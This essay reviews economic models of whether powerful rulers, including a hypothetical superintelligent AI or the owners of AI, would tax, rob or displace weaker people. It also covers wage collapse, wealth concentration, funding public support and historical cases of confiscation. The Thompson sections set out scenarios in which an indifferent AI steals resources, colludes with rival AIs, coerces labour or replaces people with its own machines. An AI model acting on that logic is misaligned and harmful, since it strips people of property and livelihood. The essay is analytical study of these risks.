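When the rulers' share of market income reaches one half, they stop taxing others for their own benefit. McGuire and Olson proved that any majority with a large enough share of market income behaves this way, and called such a majority's interest "super-encompassing". Azfar and McGuire (2001) write in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that such a group treats the powerless as well as it treats itself.

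The formula assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate. Under that assumption, if the owners of AI end up running governments, they might earn well over half of all income and so choose a zero tax. But if they could tax the poor separately, and didn't depend on what the poor produce, they would choose the same 50 percent as a lone autocrat. Even a zero tax wouldn't help someone who has no income, because the owners may also give her nothing.

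The 50 percent figure depends on how much less people produce when taxes rise. If output is 100(1 − *t*)^*e* at tax rate *t*, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + *e*). The example above has *e* = 1. With a weaker response, *e* = 0.25, the ruler takes 80 percent, and with no response he takes everything. Human workers can protect themselves by slowing down, hiding crops or leaving. Obedient machines already built would keep producing at any tax rate, although their owners might stop building new ones.

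An encompassing interest also gives rulers a reason to spend money on their subjects. In Azfar and McGuire's restatement of the model, a selfish ruler pays for roads, courts and defence until the last unit spent brings him one unit of extra tax. At a 50 percent tax rate, he funds anything that adds at least two units of output per unit of cost. A vaccine that keeps farm workers healthy could easily meet this threshold, but a nursing home would not unless it freed relatives to work.

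All this requires a ruler who expects to stay in power. Olson pointed out that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield during his rule. Ignoring discounting, a ruler who expects to rule for ten years gains by seizing a house worth 100 units that yields 5 a year in tax, while one who expects to rule for thirty years does better by taxing it. A ruler with no stake in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life.

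Azfar and McGuire find that, in their model, weak people can't protect themselves from a predatory central state by governing themselves locally. The autocrat already taxes more than a democracy would, so a local government that raised taxes further to build roads would do more harm than good. The best it can do for its voters is to shut down. This result concerns governments that tax income to pay for productive investments, and local people may have other reasons to pool money, such as feeding neighbours who can't work.

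Olson also did not expect subjects to overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off without him. Each rebel takes the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Olson thought democracy usually emerged where no leader or group was strong enough to overpower all the others, as in England after its civil wars. Such a balance of power would be harder to reach if a few people controlled armies of machines.

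### Thompson's four cases

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applied this reasoning to machines in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a paper that first appeared in 2025. He grants the pessimists several assumptions, imagining a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs zinc to make them, and humans own the zinc. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

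In the mildest case, a human government can still punish the AI. If the AI steals zinc, people can take it back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on the AI's electricity. They will do so only if this leaves them better off than letting the theft pass. The AI anticipates their choice, so it buys the zinc if it expects to be punished and steals it otherwise. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

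That is a serious gap for the least capable people today. If punishing the AI costs 50 units, a mine worth 1,000 is safe, but a smallholding worth 5 is not. A government might still punish small thefts on principle or to build a reputation for doing so, but the model has only one round and does not include these motives.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals that each control their own area. Humans have an exit option: they can move themselves or their assets out of a coercer's reach. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only a little each year to keep them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

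This kind of competition protects people whom the rivals want. A skilled metalworker could probably find another master, but a man who needs round-the-clock care can't easily move, and no AI that wanted zinc would take less to attract him. Thompson also notes that the AI systems might collude, and then nobody could get better terms by moving from one to another.

His third case is Olson's settled bandit in machine form. A single AI rules, and nobody can punish it or escape. It can take everything now, for a gain of *S*, but people then lose the incentive to produce and it gets only *s* in each later year. Or it can take a moderate tax *T* every year. If *d* is again the discount factor, taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

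d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Thompson gives no numbers, but if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI would fall below it only if it were so impatient that it preferred 67 units now to 100 next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed training AI systems to care only about the short term, to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making a powerful system behave like a roving bandit. That danger arises only if the system gains power despite the training.

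An AI that could last a long time may still lose power soon. Suppose it values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, but expects a 30 percent chance of losing control to a rival or a newer model before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.665, just below the threshold in the example. Rivals that can't offer people an escape could therefore make things worse, by giving the ruler a reason to take more now.

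Thompson also suggests that a dominant AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a fair procedure, so that people feel safe enough to produce more. Olson doubted such promises from human rulers, because no judge in an autocracy can overrule the autocrat. An AI might find better ways to commit itself, for instance by letting people inspect its code, but this would only work if they could understand the code.

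In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. Thompson borrows here from Peter Leeson's model of trade between producers and bandits in precolonial Africa. People refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants zinc must pay in advance and wait for people to produce it.

Whether the AI offers credit again depends on its patience. Suppose zinc is worth *E* to the AI after paying, and ignoring humans is worth *I*. The AI offers credit if its discount factor over the wait is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, the factor must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone at subsistence.

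This bargain looks more fragile than the others. Thompson assumes that people who take the payment and produce nothing end up worse off than if they had kept their promise, because the AI seizes their few subsistence supplies. But he doesn't count the work they avoid by cheating. If they dislike that work more than losing those supplies, they will cheat, and an AI that foresees this won't pay. The threat to stop producing also works only if people can survive without trade. A farmer with her own land can fall back on growing food for her family, but a tenant in a large city can't.

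Thompson concludes that theft goes unrestrained only if punishment, exit and patience all fail at once, which is a good reason not to treat catastrophe as certain for the population as a whole. But two of these three protections have already failed for anyone who can't move and whom a government won't bother to defend.

### When the land is worth more without its people

Patience protects people only if they bring in more each year while they still have reason to work than after they have lost everything. Thompson assumes this from the start by making *T*, the yearly revenue in the first case, larger than *s*, the yearly revenue in the second. In his account *s* is low because robbed people produce little. But an AI that seized their land could also put its own machines on it, and *s* should include the earnings from those machines.

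Raising *s* in the example, while leaving *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, gives these thresholds:

| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 1.00 |

No discount factor below 1 reaches the last threshold. If the AI can earn 40 a year from the land without its people, stealing brings in 100 this year and 40 every year after that, while taxing brings in 40 every year. Stealing is therefore better however patient the AI is. This calculation is not in Thompson's paper, and his assumption that *T* exceeds *s* rules out this case.

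A ruler could gain by replacing people with machines even if those people produce more than they need to live. Suppose a family farm produces 60 units a year and the family needs 30 to live. The most a ruler can take without starving them is 30. If machines could earn 40 from the same farm after their own costs, a ruler who kept the family would lose 10 a year. Olson noticed something similar among hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

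A ruler's patience can even harm the people being taxed. Suppose a ruler who collects 40 a year in taxes could pay 100 once for machines that would use the same land and earn 60 a year from next year on. Replacing the taxpayers with machines would be worthwhile only for a ruler patient enough to have a discount factor above 0.83. People are therefore safe under Thompson's patient autocrat only while no such investment is available.

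How soon that point might come depends on what is scarce. A new AI might rely for years on people to dig ore, repair power lines and build its robots, and *s* would be low during that time. Even later, it would gain little by forcing people from their homes if land and energy were plentiful elsewhere. The danger is greatest where machines and people need the same limited resources, such as cheap electricity, fresh water or flat land near a grid.

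Thompson treats humanity as a single taxpayer, which hides a further problem for the least capable. If a hundred people pay 40 units in total and thirty of them pay nothing, the ruler has no direct financial interest in keeping those thirty alive. They may still be protected indirectly. If a ruler neglected a disabled child, the parents might flee or stop working, and the ruler would lose their taxes. Someone whom no productive person cares about would not have this protection.

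Thompson answers the worry that a superior AI wouldn't need humans with comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrated with the lawyer and her accountant. On this argument, an AI short of processing power would leave zinc mining to people and save its processors for harder work. But a superintelligent system could build simple machines to run the mine instead of using its best processors, and those machines would compete with the miners for energy and land. Even the job in which a person has a comparative advantage may produce less than the value of the resources the person uses up.

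The weaker party may gain nothing from trade when the gap in ability is large. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models the flow of money among human and AI agents that produce for one another. In the model's equilibrium, when some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the weaker ones don't buy from them and so get no economic benefit from them. The weak might manage quite well in a separate economy if they still had land, tools and safety. But if the two groups barely trade, the strong lose less income by driving the weak out.

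Thompson's second reply concerns an AI that wants nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, in line with the economist Ronald Coase's argument that polluters and their victims can bargain when doing so costs little. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the stronger people's incentive to find a way to pay.

The reply that people could pay an AI not to harm them is weaker. An AI that has no use for anything humans own has no reason to accept payment. If the AI does want something people have, it may be able to take it, which brings back the problem of theft. Poor people also can't pay in proportion to the harm they suffer. A village whose entire wealth is 5 units can't pay an AI enough to give up a gain of 10 from ruining the village's water, even if the villagers will die without that water. And an AI that learned people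 would pay it to stop polluting might start polluting to get paid.

### Forced labour when work loses value

Thompson argues that the same logic applies to slavery. A patient slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and schooling where these raised the value it could extract, and would avoid cruelty that reduced output. This does not explain when a strong party gains from forcing people to work.

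Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can make refusing a job worse for the worker. He offers her a contract and at the same time spends money on "guns", a term that covers guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor him and other ways to pressure workers. If she refuses, she gets what she could have elsewhere (her outside option), minus the harm the guns do to her. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, which determines how likely the job is to succeed. The employer can pay her for success and punish her for failure, but he can't fine her because she has no wealth.

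An employer can use guns to make refusing a job worse for the worker, which lets him offer her a lower payment for success. Each unit cut from that payment saves him 0.9 units on average if she succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.1 if she succeeds once in ten. Coercion is therefore most profitable where employers want hard work, and an employer with richer land or a better mine uses more of it. As a result, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. Coercion makes her work harder, but it harms her more than it benefits the employer.

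In the model, a better outside option for the worker reduces coercion. It makes effort more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it. Guns then save him less, so he uses fewer of them. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the reduction in guns.

Scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers make, so employers gain more by coercing them, but it also raises what workers could earn elsewhere. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and serfdom then declined in the west but later intensified in the east. As *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts, Evsey Domar attributed eastern serfdom to the loss of population, and Robert Brenner objected that western Europe had lost a comparable share of its people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants had more cities to escape to.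 Eastern cities were also weaker, and eastern landlords could sell farm goods to the west at high prices.

Advanced AI would have the opposite effect of a plague, because it would add a huge supply of workers. In the model, this lowers both the value of a forced worker's output and her outside option, and coercion becomes more attractive if her outside option falls further. Suppose a farm worker produces 100 units for a landlord and could earn 50 in a city, a gap of 50. If AI first takes over office work, the city wage might fall to 20 while her farm work is still worth 90. The gap grows to 70, and the landlord has more reason to coerce her. If robots later reduce the value of her farm work to 30, the gap shrinks to 10 and he has little reason to. These numbers are invented, and economists disagree about what AI will do to wages, but AI could plausibly take over office work before farm work,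 since software work has been much easier to automate than physical work.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a worker produces more for the employer than she could get elsewhere. Coercion can be profitable without this assumption if guns are cheap enough, but no employer would spend more on guns than the forced work was worth to him. If AI made her work worth so little that coercion stopped, that would be a real gain for her, but it would not give her an income. Her welfare in the model is her outside option minus the amount of guns the employer uses, so if AI has also destroyed her outside option, she has nothing even without coercion. A landlord who no longer wants her labour may still want the land she lives on, and he only has to evict her to get it.

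## Economic models of wages, ownership and public support

Losing a coercive employer does a worker little good if she then has no income. She could live on wages if they were high enough, on income from assets she owned, or on public support. Economists have modelled all three for a world in which machines can do most or all work.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

By the principle of comparative advantage, people could always find something to sell to a more capable AI, just as a lawyer can gain by hiring an accountant who is slower at accounting than she is. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would get a good price.

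Suppose an AI makes 100 units of some product an hour, costs $1 an hour to run, and is available in any quantity. Each unit then costs 1 cent. A person who makes 2 units an hour can earn at most 2 cents an hour, because any employer would rather run the AI than pay her more.

She may do better in another job. If the AI can clean only 20 rooms an hour, a clean room costs 5 cents, so if she cleans 2 rooms an hour she can earn up to 10 cents an hour. That is five times her pay for making the product, but still very little. Cleaning is her comparative advantage because she is a tenth as productive as the AI at cleaning and only a fiftieth as productive at making the product.

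If machines cut a worker's pay to 10 cents an hour, whether she could live on it would depend on prices. If they also cut the prices of food, clothes and housing by the same proportion, she would be no worse off. But if a room still cost $500 a month, she would have to work 5,000 hours to pay each month's rent, far more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

Her pay would also be higher if AI were scarce. If firms competing for a limited number of machines bid the rent up to $1,000 an hour, each unit of the product would cost $10 and she could earn up to $20 an hour making it. Her wage therefore depends on both what the machines can do and how quickly owners build more of them.

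### Wages when machines can do all work

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold in this ranking, which rises over time. The tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

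To see what this does to wages, take one unit of labour and three units of machinery, and let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can stand in for another) is 0.5, their production function gives an output of

Y = 1 / (a²/3 + (1 − a)²)

until *a* reaches three quarters, after which output stays the same.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
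|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce. Once 75 percent of tasks are automated, the remaining quarter still need people, but workers are no longer scarce, so some have to do work that machines can also do. Because those workers would take any job that paid better, everyone's wage collapses to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

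More machinery can delay the collapse. With nine units instead of three, the wage at 75 percent would be 4. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes people replaceable, and investment, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If machines can do everything, investment no longer raises the wage, which in the example is 1 however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In one, some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years or within 5, a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023. The economy then grows about ten times as fast, but wages collapse. In the last, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and investment later restores them. Workers with savings could live on them until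 wages recover, but others might be unable to pay for food.

They also modelled workers with different skills, and found that a shrinking group of stars earned more and more while most people's labour lost much of its value. Society could keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" might keep wages growing. But the least capable people today would be unlikely to get such jobs, so they would depend on demand for priests and judges also raising the pay for simpler human work.

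A more recent model, in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), seems more hopeful. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which the economy can grow without. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may still have some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay can't rise above the cost of the compute that could replace them, because employers would then switch to machines.

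Everyone's wage is thus tied to the cost of copying their work while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21. On those figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison. His result describes that distant limit better than the next few years.

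A negligible share of a huge economy could still be a decent income, and Restrepo proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, the zone would gain output worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. If their old wages were higher, the move would raise total output. But a competitive market already produces the most it can, so these workers must already earn at least as much as before.

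This is more compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse than it seems, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no compute at all. In the table, the wage after full automation is 1, the same as when machines can't do anything. Wages are higher in between because machines make human work more productive while that work is still needed. People earn today's wages with the help of a great deal of machinery, so both models allow a large fall from them.

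Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. As he notes, it fails if the zone without AI also needs land or energy, because that zone would have to compete with AI firms for them. He answers that the combined income from labour, land and other such resources would still rise, and that we own those resources just as we own our labour. Many people own no land, though. If wages fell from 80 to 40 while land rents rose from 20 to 70, the total would rise from 100 to 110, but tenants would earn half as much and pay much higher rents.

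The proof also concerns the total wages of all workers. Restrepo finds that if better algorithms suddenly allow machines to take over the last task that a group of workers had to itself, that group's pay drops at once, even if other people's pay rises. Results about wages also don't apply to people who could not earn a living even before AI.

### Who would own the machines

As wages lose importance, more income goes to people who own assets. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in his July 2026 speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth. The top tenth hold 59 percent, and the top thousandth hold 15 percent. Barr described one scenario in which AI widens these gaps, though he did not predict it, and another in which cheap AI tools help less skilled workers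 catch up.

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make gaps in wealth grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. Extra hammers added little without extra workers, so building up capital lowered its return and raised wages. Robots that work without people would remove that check on the concentration of wealth.

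Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital, even if everyone saved and earned at the same rates. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

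Much of poorer Americans' wealth is housing, which Trammell and Patel regard as a bad investment for an automated age. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone build robots, and the very rich won't compete to live in it. But these measures of inequality don't count the protection a house gives its owner. Someone who owns her home outright doesn't have to find $500 a month for a room, whatever happens to her wages and share prices.

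People who own little capital would also find it harder to recover from bad luck. Today a person who spends her savings on an operation can earn some of the money back. If nobody could earn much by working, she would stay poor, and so might her children. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, so that the poorest don't permanently run out.

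Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once workers add little to output. Natural resources could help some countries, but they bring in only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

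In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case, since capital can take a larger share of income without taking all of it. For labour's share to reach zero, machines must either replace people perfectly in every task or keep multiplying for ever. They will keep multiplying only if the return on each new machine always covers its loss of value and compensates savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because a machine loses value sooner when a better one is about to come out. Albrecht thinks capital's share might well settle at 60 or 70 percent. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of them are false.

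Albrecht is right that a zero share for labour takes stronger assumptions than a falling share. His middle case, in which labour keeps a 30 or 40 percent share, is much better than a zero share for people who can still find good jobs. It may not be much better for someone with no wealth and little to offer an employer, because most of labour's share could go to other workers.

### Whether small owners could keep their share

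A person who owns some wealth when advanced AI arrives could hire an AI adviser and copy whatever the most successful investors do. Paul Christiano called a similar idea in AI safety research the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. The assumption is roughly that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain about as much (paulfchristiano, 2019, *The strategy-stealing assumption*). If this holds for wealth, owners with equally good advisers should keep roughly the share of total wealth they start with.

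Christiano explained in the comments on his post that he was assuming this for the sake of argument, not claiming that it would happen by itself. The assumption can fail if owners earn different returns. If two people start with equal wealth, earn 5 and 8 percent a year, and reinvest everything, they hold about 30 and 70 percent of their combined wealth after thirty years.

Large investors are likely to earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell and Patel note that some investments have fixed costs that only large investors find worth paying, and that many fast-growing companies are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect people with the same budget for investment advice to get equally good advice, but a billionaire can spend far more on it than a cleaner can. AI might narrow the gap in returns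 by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

Living expenses also slow the growth of people's wealth. If the owner who earns 5 percent spends 3 percent of her wealth each year on living expenses, her wealth grows by only 2 percent a year, and after thirty years she has about 15 percent of the total instead of 30 percent. A rich owner can live on a tiny part of her returns, and an AI system that holds property doesn't need to buy food.

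Human judgement is another weak point. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, objected that people make mistakes about what they want and may not understand a complicated plan well enough to copy it. An AI adviser that respects its client's wishes would have to follow her mistaken ones too, and could lose out to an AI that is not bound by anyone's wishes. Christiano replied that he meant broad instructions, such as making money and leaving the client in control of it. But he shared some of the worry, saying that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

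An owner's share of total wealth can shrink without making her poor. The owner who reinvests everything at 5 percent has more than four times her original wealth after thirty years, although her share has fallen from 50 to 30 percent. The lower share hurts her if richer owners bid up the price of land and energy, or if their wealth gives them the power to take what she owns. People who start with no wealth will still have none, even if copying works perfectly.

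### How governments could raise the money

People with neither wages nor property would have to depend on others, mainly the state. Modern governments raise most of their money by taxing wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect AI to erode both sources. First, as machines replace workers, taxes on consumption may have to replace taxes on wages. Later, as AI systems use up a growing share of what the economy produces, taxing human consumption would no longer be enough, and governments would have to tax the systems themselves.

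They compare this later stage to harvesting a stock of fish. Suppose AI systems own machines worth 100 units that grow by 10 percent a year. If people take all the growth, they get 10 units every year. If they take 5 percent of the stock each year instead, they get only 5 units in the first year, but the stock keeps growing, and after fifteen years they get more than 10 units a year. The best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present, and hungry people can't wait fifteen years for a larger harvest.

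A consumption tax can help the poor even though they pay it. If nine poor people spend 20 units each and an owner spends 1,000, a 10 percent tax raises 118 units. If the government shares this equally among all ten, each gets 11.8, so the nine who paid only 2 each gain 9.8. But if the owner spends just 100 and reinvests the rest, the tax raises 28 units and each poor person gains only 0.8. Trammell and Patel point out that owners will eventually spend whatever they invest, though they may wait for a government with lower taxes.

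Taxing AI used in production might discourage investment. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore argues that governments should distinguish the AI services that people use from the AI that firms use to produce other things. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that researchers study a token tax, which follows this principle. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and a 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to every dollar billed to a final customer. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts and report them to the government.

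The tax applies where people use AI, wherever the AI company keeps its servers or reports its profits, so countries without AI companies would get some revenue too. The problems Irwin and colleagues list include people who run models on their own computers, and languages in which the same sentence takes more tokens. The revenue might be small compared with what people need. The tax falls only on final customers, so a firm that replaced its whole staff with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used in production. Paying $10,000 a year to 100 million people costs $1 trillion, and a 10 percent tax would raise that only if final customers spent $10 trillion a year on AI services.

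Governments could also own part of the AI economy. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its income. Korinek and Lockwood also consider sovereign wealth funds, which invest for a country, and windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the country of 100 people described earlier, the ten owners of AI together received 10,000 units a year, while the other ninety each fell 10 units short of what they needed. A public fund that owned a tenth of the owners' firms would get about 1,000 units a year, enough to pay every citizen 10.

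A fund spares the government from collecting a new tax each year, but whoever runs it can stop the payments. Trammell and Patel prefer to spread ownership among individuals, partly because this also spreads power. They favour high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby.

Owners could avoid a tax on capital by investing elsewhere. Factories are hard to move, but an owner can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and all new investment goes to the other country, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories also don't need a skilled workforce nearby,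 so owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

Trammell and Patel think that a steep tax on capital would need agreement among countries. Governments can put pressure on tax havens today because the havens are small, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Albrecht adds that while people still work for a living, taxing capital hurts them, because they have fewer machines to work with and earn less. This matters less to someone who can't work and would receive the tax revenue.

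Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel reject taxes on land and other natural resources as a way to limit inequality, because these resources bring in only about 5 percent of income and no tax on them can raise more than that. Feeding people is a more modest aim than limiting inequality. In the country of 100 people, 5 percent of all income is 590 units, about two thirds of what the ninety lack. If the economy doubled while their needs and earnings stayed the same, the tax could raise more than enough to cover the shortfall. Rising land prices would hurt tenants but would also bring in more revenue to support them.

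### Whether anyone would agree to pay

In a rich automated economy, governments could probably afford basic support if they could tax even a small part of the income. But the people in control might not choose to pay for it. In models like Restrepo's, extra output comes almost entirely from compute, so owners lose very little income if people without work get nothing.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists precedents for large changes in taxation, including the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax and the value added tax. He regards them all as responses, sometimes late, to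 major shifts in the economy. But governments made those changes when they still needed their citizens to work, and often to fight.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that democracy might not last if an elite had a robot army and no need for workers. They answer that people can have power because their work is needed or because they can do damage, and that technology might spread the power to do damage even as it removes the need for their work. They hope societies can give everyone enough of this power to have a say in the laws but not enough to cause a catastrophe, though they don't explain how. People too ill to threaten anyone would still depend on others.

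Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax soon, before AI revenue makes them indifferent to their citizens. Passing the tax early could help, since companies and voters would get used to it. But a later government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it or keep the money.

People in poor countries have an even weaker claim, because most of the owners live elsewhere and answer to other governments. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable, but they call hoping for it even more utopian than hoping for a global tax on capital. A token tax would give a poor country some revenue of its own, but only in proportion to what its residents could afford to spend on AI.

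## Case histories of conquest and confiscation

In the economic models of taking and taxing, a strong party spares people if their work brings in more than their land or wealth would without them. This section compares that prediction with what rulers, traders and invaders did in five episodes, from medieval England to nineteenth-century New Zealand. For each episode, the comparison covers how large the gap in power was, whether the strong wanted people's work or only their land, whether the weak could leave, whether they had allies or a protector, and what they kept. The weak in these cases were whole communities with their own leaders and property, not the poorest members of a larger society.

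### Selling to stronger raiders

In the late precolonial period, people around the Upper Zambezi and Kasai, in the interior of Central Africa, produced goods that travelling middlemen wanted. According to *African Political Economy*, the middlemen tended to be stronger than the producers, and since there were no police, they were generally better off robbing the producers than trading with them. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes two ways the producers got them to trade anyway.

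Credit was one defense against raids. If a middleman paid first and collected his goods later, a village could keep little worth stealing. Suppose a village can produce 100 units in a season but has only 10 in store. A middleman who raids it gains 10. If he instead advances goods worth 50 and collects 100 at the end of the season, he gains 50. He also has a reason not to harm the villagers until they have repaid him.

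Producers also demanded tribute from travelling traders. Leeson regards this as a premium for the risk of dealing with stronger people. If one caravan in ten stole 50 units from a village, the village could cover its average loss by charging every caravan 5 units on arrival.

Thompson based his case of an AI that pays for zinc in advance on this history. It is encouraging because the producers got paid even though no government protected them. But credit protects only goods that nobody has made yet. It can't protect land or the people themselves, because both already exist and can be seized immediately. West central Africa was also the largest source of captives for the Atlantic slave trade.

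### England's Jewish lenders

England's Jews had wealth but no armed force to protect it. They came after the Norman Conquest of 1066 as subjects of the king, who let them lend money but barred them from almost all other business with Christians. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, but the ban did not cover loans between faiths, so Jewish lenders had few competitors. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, asks why kings protected these lenders for so long when they could have seized everything the lenders owned.

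His answer is that the king made more money by taxing them than he would have by seizing their loans. Suppose they have lent £1,000 at 40 percent interest and need 10 percent to stay in business. The king can tax away the other 30 percent, or £300 a year. If he seizes the loans, the ban on interest means he has to call in the £1,000 and use it himself. Taxing earns him more unless his own projects return over 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but 43 percent seems to have been a usual rate in England, higher than in Italy or Spain.

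The kings protected this income. They helped lenders collect debts, and in the 1190s they made lenders register their loans, with copies kept in chests with three locks. By one estimate, Jews paid about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, or a seventh of royal revenue. The historian Robert Stacey told Barzel that the estimate puts the king's total revenue too low, so the true share was smaller. But the kings valued Jews only as lenders. A Jew who became a Christian lost the right to charge interest, and the king confiscated the convert's property.

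Garcia (2015) argues that fear of seizure reduced lending even when the king refrained from seizing assets, because lenders called in loans early. The nobles, who were among the main borrowers, responded by limiting what the king could gain from loans he acquired. Garcia thinks the later collapse of these limits probably contributed to the lenders' decline.

Italian lenders began doing business in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. The priory of Canterbury dealt with Jewish lenders before 1244 and with Italians over the next fifty years. In the example above, if competition pushed the interest rate down to 25 percent, the king could collect only £150 a year in tax. He would then gain by seizing the loans if he could earn more than 15 percent on the money.

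In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of English Jews' movable property, and more confiscatory taxes followed. Jewish lenders could not easily have escaped with their wealth, because much of it was debts that only English officials could enforce. In 1290 Edward I expelled the community, which by then was small and poor.

The timing fits Barzel's theory, but he calls his own evidence "rather spotty". He couldn't measure what the king could earn on confiscated money, and he can't explain why the Italians thought themselves safe. His conclusion that the results strongly support the theory therefore seems too confident. Ovrut notes in *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews* that scholars have long argued about why Edward expelled the Jews. According to *The Expulsion of the Jews from England in 1290*, writers of the time gave only "the most meagre information" about the causes.

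Barzel himself thinks Edward gave in to popular hatred of Jews. Both explanations could be true, since a king who no longer earned much from the Jews had less reason to stand up to people who hated them. Hatred of Jews can't explain what happened to the Templars, a Christian order that had become a major lender in France. The French king confiscated their property at about the same time as the Jews', and by then Italians had a large role in French finance too.

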